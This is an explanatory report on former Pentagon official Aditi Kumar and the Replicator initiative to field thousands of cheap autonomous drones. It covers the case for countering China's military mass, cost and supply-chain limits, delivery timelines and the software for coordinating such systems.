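# Aditi Kumar on Military Competition with China and the Case for Mass Autonomous Systems

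## Who is Aditi Kumar, and what was Replicator for?

Aditi Kumar is a former US defence official who worked from September 2023 to early 2025 at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Her main task was Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles and munitions within two years, chiefly to counter China's larger armed forces. She coordinated the day-to-day work and explained it to Congress in briefings and to other audiences in a few talks. She did not invent Replicator, and more senior officials made the final decisions about it.

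Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence who launched Replicator, made most of the explicit argument about China's numbers. Kumar spoke more about how a slow institution could get equipment to its troops quickly.

### Career

Kumar emigrated from India at age nine and grew up in Missouri, according to *Aditi Kumar*, a profile by Perry World House, which later hosted her. She studied economics and international studies at the University of Pennsylvania, earned master's degrees in business and public policy at Harvard, and became a principal at the consultancy Oliver Wyman. She was then executive director of Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, where she also led the Economic Diplomacy Initiative, a programme on the overlap between economic policy and foreign affairs.

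That work already dealt with China, though as a financial and technological rival. In November 2019 the initiative staged a mock White House meeting in which North Korea used a Chinese digital currency to escape US sanctions. Kumar played the deputy national security adviser. The brief that followed, the Belfer Center's *Digital Currency Wars* (2020), concluded that cooperation with China would be key on most economic matters. In *Could China's Digital Currency Unseat the Dollar?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Kumar and Rosenbach (2020) described a similar scenario in which Iran evaded the dollar. After a series of seminars that autumn, which the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age* summarises, Kumar said that innovation and leadership in setting global standards would be "integral to U.S. national security and influence in the Indo-Pacific region".

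In her first Pentagon post, she was senior adviser to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose office oversees the buying and upkeep of equipment, and senior adviser for industrial policy. Her Harvard biography, the Belfer Center's *Aditi Kumar*, credits her with efforts to expand missile and munitions production, secure supply chains and apply the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government steer private industry towards defence needs. An older biography, the Potomac Officers Club's *Aditi Kumar*, adds military aid to Ukraine. So before Replicator, she had worked on the defence industrial base (the companies, workers and suppliers able to produce military equipment) while the war in Ukraine was exposing its limits.

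Sources differ on Kumar's title at DIU. The Pentagon called her deputy director of strategy, policy, and national security partnerships in January 2024, and by December 2024 she was listed as deputy director. Biographies written since she left say principal deputy director, and the Belfer Center adds that she was DIU's highest-ranking political official, meaning its most senior Biden administration appointee. In 2026, Hicks also said Kumar was appointed principal deputy director in September 2023, but she may have been using Kumar's last title rather than her first.

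Kumar left in the early weeks of 2025, as the administration changed. She has since become a senior fellow at the Belfer Center and a non-resident research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Aditi Kumar*. She is also a visiting fellow for the 2025–2026 academic year at Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania.

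### What Replicator set out to do

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at a defence-industry conference in Washington. The goal was to field attritable autonomous systems in "multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline at August 2025. The domains, or places where forces fight, are the air, land, the water's surface and underwater. The Pentagon later named this first round Replicator 1 to distinguish it from Replicator 2, which followed in September 2024 and was devoted to defences against small drones.

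"Attritable" is Pentagon jargon that usually means cheap enough to risk on dangerous missions but capable enough to matter on them, according to the report of the speech by TWZ (2023), a defence news site. The term has no set price limit. TWZ noted that the Air Force had begun to prefer "affordable mass", because "attritable" might overstate its willingness to lose the aircraft.

An autonomous system is an uncrewed vehicle or munition that performs some tasks without continuous human direction. Some only hold their course when their radio link fails, while others can search an area or coordinate with nearby machines. Hicks wanted systems that would keep working when an enemy had degraded or cut their communications. She also promised to build and field them under the Pentagon's existing ethical rules for AI, and TWZ inferred from this that people might still make the decisions about lethal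 force. So calling a Replicator system "autonomous" does not by itself mean that it chooses its own targets.

The Switchblade is an example of what the Pentagon had in mind. It is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that can circle over an area before diving into a target and exploding. Ukrainian forces had used it against Russia, and Hicks cited it in her speech as an example of new technology helping a defender. Two years later, on a panel transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Kumar described it as "already in the pipeline" and ready to scale. She said that, if she remembered correctly, production had still been in single digits, but she did not say over what period. In such cases, Replicator bought many more of an existing weapon and corrected it as reports came back from the battlefield. Kumar contrasted this with the initiative's bets on novel systems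 from newer firms, some of which might not reach large numbers within the two years.

### Why China, and why numbers

Hicks said in the speech that Replicator would help overcome "the PRC's biggest advantage, which is mass. More ships, more missiles, more people," as quoted in Defence Connect's *US officials detail 'Replicator' plan for attritable autonomous systems*. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China, and mass here means military strength that comes from numbers.

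Her answer was to keep the large, expensive platforms and add many small ones beside them. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," she said, referring to the People's Liberation Army, and she promised that American mass would be harder to plan for, to hit and to beat. She did not propose matching China ship for ship, which she said had rarely been how America won its wars. She wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". This fits what strategists call deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment afterwards.

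Replicator's focus on China followed established policy. The 2022 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's statement of its priorities, treats China as the "pacing challenge", the rival whose progress sets the standard for American planning. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (November 2023) again gives countering China's "military mass" as the purpose of the first round. It also describes how officials began selecting systems. They worked with Indo-Pacific Command, the US military command for the region that includes China and Taiwan, to identify missions that autonomous systems could perform. They surveyed what the armed services already had under way, then judged which systems to accelerate first.

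### Where the idea came from

Hicks and Sherman (2026), who launched Replicator, give the fullest account of its origin in *Move Fast and Scale*. They describe events from inside the deputy secretary's office, where Aaron Sherman was the speechwriter. They also defend their own work, but their history is detailed and includes episodes that do not flatter them.

By their account, Replicator began as an attempt to solve an administrative problem. Promising military technology often fails to get from a working prototype to production at scale, a gap known in the field as the "valley of death". In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, recommended that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on delivering one capability soon, in the hope that a visible success would make the rest of the system less rigid. She and Hicks called the plan the "Trojan Horse" and later just "The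 Thing". Hicks then chose uncrewed systems because she thought the services had neglected them for years, and because Indo-Pacific Command had put them at the top of its list of capabilities for DIU to accelerate.

Replicator therefore had two purposes from the start, and it could achieve one without the other. It could deliver useful drones to the Pacific without changing the Pentagon's habits, or change those habits even if the drones proved too few or unsuited to the theatre. Hicks tied the two purposes together in a follow-up speech in September 2023. According to the Defense Department, she presented Replicator as a way across the valley of death and said it was "not a new program of record". A program of record is an established acquisition effort with its own place in the budget. Replicator was meant to speed up programmes that the services already ran or could start under their existing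 powers.

Hicks put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Because the launch fell between budget cycles, her staff had to find most of the first half in existing accounts, and they needed the consent of Congress to move larger sums from one purpose to another. Kumar told the Brookings audience that the team had never regarded money as the constraint, because some programmes were not going to spend all their funds within the year and Replicator could use what was left. Her description leaves out the practical difficulties. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late, and Hicks and Sherman concede that their silence about funding in the meantime fed public criticism. Even then, the published figure was only "more than $200,000,000", which they say was deliberately lower than the true total to avoid revealing what the Pentagon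 was buying.

### Kumar's part

Kumar became involved after Replicator was announced. In late September 2023, Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, convened the first meeting of the steering group that would oversee the programme and announced Kumar's move to DIU. Hicks wanted the unit to be the programme's "engine room", though it had less authority than that phrase suggests. The Army, Navy and Air Force would still buy their own systems, and DIU's job was to find out what was delaying a purchase and bring together the people who could resolve it.

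Hicks gave an example in a 2024 speech. Normally a regional command, then the Joint Staff, then a military department would each confirm that a system met a recognised need, and a memo would pass between their offices for weeks. Under Replicator, they settled it on one secure call. Kumar described the same method at Brookings, saying that every organisation did what it always does, only "faster and more collaboratively". The services led the buying, the regional commanders worked out how to use the systems, and the Pentagon's research office handled testing. She said DIU could have tried to do more itself, but that would not have changed the culture of the other organisations. She admitted that this approach made it harder to corral everyone.

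Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, directed DIU and chaired the working group that met monthly between the steering group's quarterly sessions. Hicks and Sherman name him and Kumar first among those who did the most work from the summer of 2024. They also credit her with representing DIU at several dozen briefings for members of Congress, committees and staff, and presenting Replicator to think tanks and the press. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who became director of Replicator 1, recalled at Brookings that Kumar had interviewed him for the team and stressed outcomes above all.

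Michael O'Hanlon, the Brookings scholar who moderated the panel, introduced Kumar as a "crucial strategist and spokeswoman" and as one of the concept's key authors. The first description is fair, but Kumar corrected the second almost at once, saying that the definitive account would have to come from Hicks, who "really was the driving force behind this". The dates support her correction, since Hicks's office had formed the idea, chosen the focus and announced the goal before Kumar joined DIU. Hicks and Sherman also name many of the people they consulted that summer, but not Kumar.

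### What she said in public, and when

Although Kumar had the job of explaining Replicator, she said little about it publicly. She gave two talks at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in January and December 2024. GovConWire, a trade publication, published an interview, *Inside DIU 3.0 & Pentagon's Replicator Initiative With Aditi Kumar*, and a notice of a keynote at an industry summit on 31 January 2024. The long Brookings discussion of 21 August 2025 took place after she had left office.

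Secrecy partly explains this lack of detail. Hicks and Sherman say they disclosed only what they thought absolutely necessary, to signal resolve to Beijing without giving away plans. Hicks had approved the first group of systems a few weeks before Kumar spoke in January 2024, but the Pentagon would not name any of them until May, so Kumar could confirm little more than that systems had been chosen.

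Her official remarks are therefore disciplined and upbeat. In a January talk, reported in the Defense Department's *Defense Innovation Official Says Replicator Initiative Remains On Track*, she called the initiative "squarely grounded in operational need" and said that the future force must deter conflict and, if deterrence failed, win. Her tone was the same at the December event, which the Hudson Institute's *Accelerating Replicator and Fielding Technologies for Today's Fight* (2024) advertised as a discussion of progress and promise. "Sixteen months in, though, we're in good shape," she said, according to the Defense Department's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator*.

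Kumar does not mention China in her quotes in either of these official articles. She speaks of "the operational challenges laid out in the National Defense Strategy" and of moving as fast as "the threat"; the sentences about China's military build-up are the Pentagon writers' own. Given what the strategy says, she almost certainly means China, but the claim that mass is China's greatest advantage is Hicks's. At Brookings, another panellist, the retired Marine Corps commandant David Berger, argued that China could out-produce the United States.

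Kumar was franker after she left office. "Not everything went well and there was some tension," she told the Brookings audience, adding that some of the novel systems had perhaps not achieved everything they needed to in two years. A serving official under instructions to say little would probably not have volunteered that. But she was still defending a programme she had helped to run, and in the same answer she predicted that some of those systems would prove "game changing in the long term".

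## How would cheap autonomous systems offset China's numbers and factories?

The case for cheap autonomous systems starts from a pessimistic view of American industry. David Berger, the retired Marine Corps commandant, said at Brookings in August 2025 that he had concluded six to eight years earlier that the United States could not out-build China and that "they could out-produce us". He said American arms makers respond to a market, while China's follow Xi Jinping's priorities and can expand at a speed that is hard to match.

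Better technology had long made up for smaller numbers, but Berger thought that advantage was shrinking too. He expected American technology to be equal in some fields and inferior in others. American forces could once count on controlling the air over a chosen area for a set period, but he said they were quickly losing that ability.

Berger saw autonomy as "a way to make yourself bigger than you are". An uncrewed boat or aircraft adds a sensor, a weapon or a decoy without putting another crew in danger. Commanders can scatter them, so the enemy has more to find and each loss matters less. Berger wanted to start with equipment the Marines already had. An amphibious ship might carry troops one week and uncrewed vehicles the next, and an observer would struggle to tell which were aboard.

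Large numbers of small weapons could deter China from invading Taiwan. China would have to carry troops across the strait in ships that it could not quickly replace. If thousands of these weapons threatened those ships, Chinese planners would have to expect heavier losses and could be less sure of landing enough soldiers. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said he wanted to make the strait a "hellscape" for an invader.

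In late 2024 Kumar told Inside Unmanned Systems, the trade magazine behind *Next-Gen Autonomy*, that one of Replicator's goals was "to counter the PRC's military mass". She rarely named China, and her wording here closely follows DIU's official description. She emphasized the mission more. In January 2024, according to GovConWire, she said that DIU had worked with Indo-Pacific Command to "crisply define exactly the operational scenario" that the systems would affect. The scenario remains secret, so outsiders cannot check how well the chosen systems fit it.

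Kumar wanted cheap weapons to be used alongside expensive ones, not instead of them. She said at Brookings that some situations call for munitions that cost millions, and that in others "a $50,000 drone will do". T.S. Allen, the former director of Replicator 1, also expected a "high-low mix" of a small number of very capable systems and many simple ones.

### What half a billion dollars buys

Kumar's prices roughly indicate what Replicator's budget of about $500 million a year could buy. The last price in the table is an assumption, because she said only that some munitions cost several million dollars.

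| Price of one weapon | What the price represents | Number for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Kumar's example of a drone good enough for some missions | 10,000 |
| $200,000 | The upper end of what she said comparable American drones cost | 2,500 |
| $2 million | An assumed price for an advanced missile | 250 |

Whether 10,000 drones are worth more than 250 missiles depends on how many hit their targets and how much damage each hit does. Suppose four in five of the missiles hit, which makes 200 hits. If one missile hit does as much damage as ten hits from a small drone, the drones need 2,000 hits to match the missiles. At $50,000 each, $500 million buys 10,000 drones, and one in five has to hit. At $200,000 each, it buys only 2,500, and four in five have to hit, so the cheap weapon must be as reliable as the expensive one. These hit rates are invented, but the example shows why Kumar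 cared so much about price.

Drones that cannot reach their targets are useless, however cheap or numerous they are. Those with enough range must also survive gunfire and jamming. They need software to navigate and coordinate when communications fail, because otherwise the number of trained operators limits how many can fly at once. Transport, launchers, batteries and repairs add to the cost. If this support adds $50,000 to each weapon, the budget buys only 5,000 of the cheapest drones but still about 244 missiles. Berger added that the services must buy enough for training, so that troops do not use a system for the first time in the field.

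Cheap drones can be worth buying even if the enemy shoots them down, as long as shooting them down costs more than the drones do. In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) call it "bad arithmetic" to destroy a $500 quadcopter with a million-dollar missile, and conclude that the only affordable answer to a cheap swarm is another cheap swarm. This is a problem for the United States because China is well placed to build one.

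### Would it work in the Pacific?

Paparo supported the idea within limits. In a talk at Brookings (2024), nine months before Kumar's panel, he called small uncrewed systems "ideal in enclosed spaces" and agreed that they could be very important in denying the sea to an enemy. But he said "a pocket drone that can stay airborne for an hour" would not be enough in his theatre. Even at 100 miles an hour, it would cover only 100 miles, and the theatre measures about 8,000 miles by 8,000 miles.

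Paparo's other objection was about supplies. If American troops launched drones at Chinese ships from Okinawa, the Japanese island with several large US bases, they would soon need more drones, fuel and food, and the ships and aircraft bringing them would need protection over a great distance. Ukraine can fight a drone war along its front partly because its supporters can send equipment through safe territory behind it. In the Pacific, he said, the United States would have to win control of the air and sea to deliver supplies. "Oh, let's just quit on everything, we got some drones," he said mockingly, before reminding the audience that China had 2,100 fighter aircraft.

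Paparo also thought that an attritable system should cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. It is hard to build a long-range drone at that price, because flying hundreds of miles requires a larger airframe, more fuel and better navigation. So the cheapest drones suit the strait and its shores, but most of the theatre needs long-range drones, which American companies were still making too expensively.

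Allen said the Pentagon had not yet decided what it wanted drones to do. Ukraine has shown that large numbers of them can keep an enemy out of parts of the air, land and sea. But he said almost nobody in the American forces regards this kind of denial as their main job. They aim for superiority, which means controlling an area well enough to use it themselves, so they treat drones as a useful addition to everything else they want to buy. He said the United States might be putting too much into superiority, but he did not think anyone had proved it.

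How much these systems would help probably depends on whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it. Denial suits an invasion, where the defender only has to stop ships from arriving. It helps less against a blockade, because Taiwan's friends would have to get their own cargo ships through. Michael O'Hanlon, who interviewed Paparo, said he worried more about a blockade because a long operation to break one would be very hard. Paparo was confident that his forces could break a blockade.

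In reply to the idea that drones would make the rest of the arsenal obsolete, Kumar said that traditional buyers and innovators each accuse the other of wanting all or nothing, but "nobody is saying that". Her remark is fair to Replicator's leaders. Hicks and Sherman also deny that Hicks ever thought mass alone would be enough to prevail.

Kumar said she was not asking for a huge defence budget and that the Pentagon could find savings in its "traditional exquisite systems", meaning highly capable and costly ones. She also said the half billion dollars a year for autonomous systems should be "magnitudes" larger. If the total defence budget hardly grows, some expensive programmes will have to shrink, but she did not say which.

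Her call for balance does not address an objection from Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute. In *House Armed Services Committee*, his testimony to Congress soon after Replicator's launch, Clark argued that adding mass to the existing force was unlikely to improve its ability to deter or defeat China, even if the programme delivered everything it promised. China would be fighting close to home and has few duties elsewhere, so it can put out targets more cheaply and in greater numbers than the United States can produce successful shots at them. Competing on numbers alone would leave the Pentagon "perpetually playing catch-up".

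Clark instead wanted to use the same machines to make American operations less predictable. China's armed forces study how American units normally operate and build weapons to break the links between those units. Uncrewed systems that only accompany crewed ships and aircraft would be just as predictable. He proposed that commanders combine existing drones, sensors and crewed units in changing ways, so that Chinese planners could not prepare for one pattern of attack. He thought this approach fit Hicks's emphasis on the creativity of American troops but not her emphasis on mass.

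His comparison of targets and shots is strongest for things that China can produce cheaply in large numbers, such as decoys and mobile launchers. It is weaker for the large ships that would carry an army to Taiwan, because they are slow to build and hard to hide. The argument for Replicator is therefore strongest in the narrow case of an attempted landing that starts with the drones already close by. By December 2024, when Clark helped to host Kumar at the Hudson Institute, where he works, the institute was promoting Replicator as a programme that drew on American adaptability and innovation.

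### Competing where China is strongest

It seems odd to challenge China with a product that depends on cheap manufacturing if China's advantage is its factories. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who had also testified to Congress about Replicator, told Inside Unmanned Systems that "the Chinese can manufacture all this stuff" and that Americans would have to be quicker and smarter.

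The people who ran Replicator acknowledged China's lead in small drones. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their components. The Defense Innovation Unit told Congress that China dominates both the commercial drone industry and its supply chain. Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, expect that manufacturing capacity to be a huge advantage if a war over Taiwan drags on.

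Feldmann and Keselman estimate that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to make one billion armed drones annually, using less than 1 per cent of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5 per cent of its battery output. They are estimating potential output, and both advocate a large American drone-building programme; one is a manufacturing entrepreneur. The drones would be very small, since the estimate allows 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries for the billion, or 250 watt-hours each, roughly what four or five laptops hold. Few would get across the Pacific, though many could be dangerous near Taiwan. Under Feldmann and Keselman's plan, the United States could reach 100 million a year by the fifth year, a tenth of the Chinese figure.

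After leaving office, Kumar conceded at Brookings that American producers could not yet match what some adversaries made for tens of thousands of dollars, and that their prices were still "multiples of that". Her example was Iran's Shahed, a long-range drone that flies into its target, not a Chinese system. She welcomed an American project to copy it, which DIU had started to work on, because the project aimed for $10,000 to $50,000 per drone, while comparable American models cost $150,000 to $200,000, or three to twenty times as much. A squadron in the Middle East was equipped with the copy, called LUCAS, by December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

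She also admitted that Replicator's quantities, though ambitious, "didn't really stress test" the supply chains. An order for hundreds of thousands of systems would expose problems that an order for thousands had not, and the United States would have to learn to make batteries and other critical components at that scale. Allen said that almost all the processing of most critical minerals happens in China and Malaysia.

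*The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces this dependence part by part. China produces about 90 per cent of the world's sintered magnets, the powerful kind used in drone motors. It also processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and makes more than 70 per cent of the graphite material for battery anodes. The Pentagon often cannot tell where its contractors' suppliers get these materials, so an American-made drone may still contain Chinese magnets.

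Drones need some materials only in quantities small enough to stockpile. A small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so 300,000 drones with four motors each would need 6 to 18 tonnes. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets and battery materials for this reason. A stockpile would keep production going for a while if China stopped exports, but a long war would still require factories outside China.

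American output in 2026 has borne out Kumar's warning. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which followed Replicator, is supposed to buy 300,000 small short-range drones by 2027. Wicker (2026), in *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival*, says that Congress has provided $2.5 billion for small drones, including more than $1 billion for this programme, after years in which the armed forces rarely spent over $100 million. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, supports the effort but writes that American production lags behind China's. Ukraine built 4.5 million drones of this size in 2025, an average of 375,000 a month, which is more than the whole American target.

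Eleven companies won places in the first round of the Drone Dominance programme in March. By August, a component shortage was slowing their deliveries, according to Roblin (2026) in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Rules against foreign parts make the shortage worse, at least for now. The Cipher Brief's *Drones Brick by Brick*, an opinion article, describes manufacturers scrambling for the few components that qualify. The rules should make supplies safer in a war with China, but they cut American firms off from the cheapest source before a replacement exists. The Pentagon has kept buying despite the shortage, and in September it planned to order about 60,000 drones from the second round's winners, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

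In November the Pentagon announced a larger figure of more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems delivered during the year, for about $782 million. But Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, a little over 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were boats or underwater vehicles. All of them went to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, so these deliveries are weak evidence of how many drones would be ready near Taiwan. The official in charge nevertheless promised to "out-build" any adversary, which Berger had thought impossible.

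Proposed spending has moved in the direction Kumar wanted. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is a hundred times Replicator's annual budget, but it is still only a request.

### Betting on new companies

Kumar proposed to address the industrial problem by bringing in more manufacturers. She said at Brookings that the Pentagon could not broaden its supplier base "unless you give new firms a shot". She considered the money well spent even if some of them missed the two-year deadline, because they would be building capacity for later.

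By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30. About three-quarters of the winners were non-traditional contractors, firms outside the usual group of defence suppliers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months* credits these figures to Hicks. Hicks and Sherman add that more than 50 subcontractors were involved, a similar share of them non-traditional, and that many of the firms were working for the Pentagon for the first time.

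This is good evidence that Replicator brought in newcomers, but weaker evidence of new industrial capacity, because a count of companies does not show how much money each received or how many drones it can build. "Non-traditional" companies are not always small or new, either. The Washington Times (2025) reported that about two-thirds of DIU's work overall went to small and medium-sized businesses, and that only around a third of those businesses were new to defence. A significant early Replicator contract went to AeroVironment, the established maker of the Switchblade.

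Whether the new firms build factories depends on how much they expect to sell. Clark told Congress in 2023 that companies that had invested in producing uncrewed systems had lost money or left the business because the Pentagon bought so few. Kara Kramer, a director at AeroVironment, told Inside Unmanned Systems that manufacturers want programmes of record because they bring predictable orders year after year. Replicator was deliberately not a programme of record. It could pay a young company to start a production line, but the Army, Navy and Air Force would have to place their own orders to keep it running.

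## How fast did Kumar say the Pentagon could move, and what was delivered?

Kumar thought the Pentagon could field new weapons much faster without new laws or a bigger budget. At Brookings, she credited Hicks with recognising that the Pentagon's trouble with innovation was "much more rooted in culture" than in legal authority or money. In January 2024, according to the Defense Department, she said Replicator should show that the department could "move as quickly as the threat is moving".

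In Ukraine, Russian jamming and other countermeasures can make a drone obsolete in as little as three months, according to observers cited in *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews. Hicks and Sherman write that the Pentagon often needs one to two years just to agree on what it wants and choose a system.

### How Replicator tried to save time

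Before Replicator, Hicks's officials had tried to map everything that slowed innovation and found more than 40 barriers. Kumar said at Brookings that fixing such problems in general was very hard, and compared it to "boiling the ocean". Under Replicator she had one concrete task, to deliver several thousand systems, and had to solve only the problems that blocked delivery. For example, many of the small suppliers had no cybersecurity framework. The team created one with the Pentagon's chief information officer, and later programmes could use it too.

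The team also worked in parallel on steps that the Pentagon usually takes one after another. In autumn 2023, some officials matched the armed services' proposals to the needs of regional commanders, while others worked out how many units the factories could make, which existing contracts could cover the purchases and where the money might come from. Hicks approved the first systems just before Christmas, about three months after the steering group first met. If the usual time is one to two years, that saved at least nine months.

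Working this way caused difficulties. Kumar said that teams that had never dealt with each other suddenly had to hand work back and forth. Hicks and Sherman also admit that, through an oversight, nobody had given DIU the authority to decide which information was secret, so another office had to write the classification rules. It did not finish until the spring of 2024.

Replicator depended on the services' cooperation, but Hicks had kept the plan from most of the Pentagon until she announced it, so that nobody could weaken it. Haley and colleagues found that this lack of consultation delayed the services' planning for training, maintenance and whatever else a unit needs before it can use a new weapon. Resistance was strongest when the services learned they would have to pay for much of Replicator at the expense of other programmes. The secrecy helped Hicks start quickly but probably slowed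 the last steps before troops could use the systems.

Replicator relied on existing legal powers partly because it had to. In July 2023, Senate appropriators refused to give the Pentagon blanket authority to start programmes in the middle of a budget year and complained that it was not fully using the powers it had. According to Haley and colleagues, the Pentagon asked to move $300 million of the services' procurement money. Leaders of four congressional committees had to approve any transfer above $15 million or 20 per cent of a budget line, whichever was lower. Congress instead cancelled the funds the Pentagon had offered up and put the money into the 2024 defence budget.

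The Pentagon had enough money, as Kumar said, but getting permission to spend it was harder. Haley and colleagues write that dealing with appropriators took far more of DIU's time than it had expected. Kumar told the Brookings audience how helpful "colorless money" had been. Congress normally funds research and production separately, but DIU could spend some of its budget on either. Her contrast between culture and budgets is too simple, because budget rules also determined how quickly Replicator could move.

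Kumar acknowledged that betting on unproven products used resources that could have gone towards Hicks's public target. A team that cared only about the number of systems would have bought more products that already worked.

### From "on track" to the deadline

In January 2024, Kumar said Replicator was on track to deliver its first systems to troops between February and August 2025. This forecast was based on very little experience, since she said her colleagues were still identifying the barriers to faster delivery.

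The early results were good. The Pentagon announced the first group of capabilities in May 2024, and troops received the first deliveries a few weeks later, about nine months after Hicks's speech. Hicks approved a second group that summer and announced it in November.

On 12 December 2024, Kumar said Replicator's two-year timetable had looked "very daunting" at first but that the effort was now in good shape. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that she expected it to reach its goal of thousands of systems by July 2025. She said the companies were "sprinting" to get them off the production lines. The Pentagon had classified the quantities, so her audience could not check how many had arrived.

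T.S. Allen said at Brookings in August 2025 that when he left the Replicator team a couple of months earlier, it had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. The rest were "still rolling off the assembly line", and he called this "a win and sort of mission accomplished". But Hicks had promised to field thousands of systems, and to meet her deadline, the manufacturers would have had to deliver most of them over the summer.

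Hicks and Sherman say Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. On whether industry delivered enough by the end of August, they write, "We cannot say for sure; if not, we cannot say why." Their history, published in June 2026, still relied on Allen's count. But *Losing the War of the Future*, published in *Foreign Affairs* the same month, concluded that Replicator had produced only hundreds of systems.

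Senior officials have praised the programme without establishing how many systems it delivered. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of systems, which does not mean it had fielded them. In December 2025, the head of Indo-Pacific Command called it "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it. His remark is good evidence that the intended user still wanted the systems and was training with them, but he gave no number.

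Replicator probably missed its deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that delays were one reason the Pentagon had moved it to another organisation. Hicks and Sherman would surely have quoted any Pentagon announcement that it had reached the goal. Kumar's December 2024 forecast was therefore too optimistic, though the Pentagon did order the drones and many may have arrived later.

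Even a few hundred drones made a difference to some units. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator gave him Switchblade 600s and two kinds of reconnaissance drone, and in exercises he found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. He had just shown the drones to Hegseth in Poland, so at least some deliveries had gone to troops far from the Pacific. Allen thought the forces that fight on land probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered.

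Allen expected the most important results to come at sea. Replicator helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats and the software to make them work in swarms from companies it had not used before. He predicted that the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of such boats by the late 2020s.

### Why software became the harder problem

Kumar changed her mind most about software. When Hicks promised thousands of systems in August 2023, "we all went to hardware", Kumar recalled at Brookings. She herself had asked how to get more machines into the field. She said that her boss, Doug Beck, had shown more foresight and that she wished she had thought about software earlier. By December 2024 she was advising the Replicator 2 team to "start early on the hardest problems", which were often software problems.

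Kumar had come to think that thousands of machines were "not that helpful" to a commander who had no way to direct them together. If a unit has drones from three companies and boats from a fourth, and each product has its own controls, the unit needs four sets of trained operators, and a drone that finds a ship cannot pass the target to a boat. Replicator therefore paid for command-and-control software, which lets people give orders to many machines and see what they report. It also paid for "collaborative autonomy", which lets the machines share information and divide tasks among themselves.

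Developers of such software need data on how the machines perform, and the Pentagon's data was spread across many organisations. Allen said the team spent about six months, longer than he had expected, gathering test results, reports from operational units and projections of future wars into a few shared places. Developers could not make full use of the data until this was done.

Kumar saw two technical hurdles ahead. The first was coordinating a mixture of aircraft, boats and other vehicles, which move differently and carry different sensors, and so are harder to coordinate than identical machines. The second was size, as she thought the difficulty jumped once a group grew beyond about 30. "We're not there yet," she said in August 2025, the month of the deadline. She did not explain the figure of 30, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the group. If every machine had to coordinate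 directly with every other, a group of 30 would have 435 pairs and a group of 100 would have 4,950. Designers can avoid much of this by dividing a swarm into smaller teams, but they then have to make the teams cooperate, even when an enemy is jamming their radios.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kumar had learned from Ukraine that the software must be updated every three to four weeks. She called this pace "incredibly fast" and said it would require much more investment from the Pentagon. She hoped regular updates would also make the services less afraid of buying something that would soon be out of date.

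Haley and colleagues report that security rules and limited bandwidth ruled out remote updates to Replicator's drones, so technicians from the manufacturers had to update them in person. This would be hard to do every month for thousands of drones spread across the Pacific.

DIU also tried to buy software separately from hardware, so that one company could improve a drone built by another. Traditional weapons often tie the two together, which leaves the Pentagon dependent on the original maker. But if a drone crashes, the software company and the manufacturer can blame each other. Companies that build whole systems told Haley and colleagues that a single supplier understands its product better and can make it more reliable.

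Software that connects Army drones to Navy boats raised a problem for the way Kumar had organised Replicator. The Army can buy and maintain its own drones, but the connecting software belongs to neither service. After leaving office, Kumar said the Pentagon still had to decide who would own and maintain it. Hicks's funding decisions reflected the same difficulty. For the second group of systems, she told the services and other sponsors to fund their own hardware but made an exception for the shared software.

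### Drones without a plan for using them

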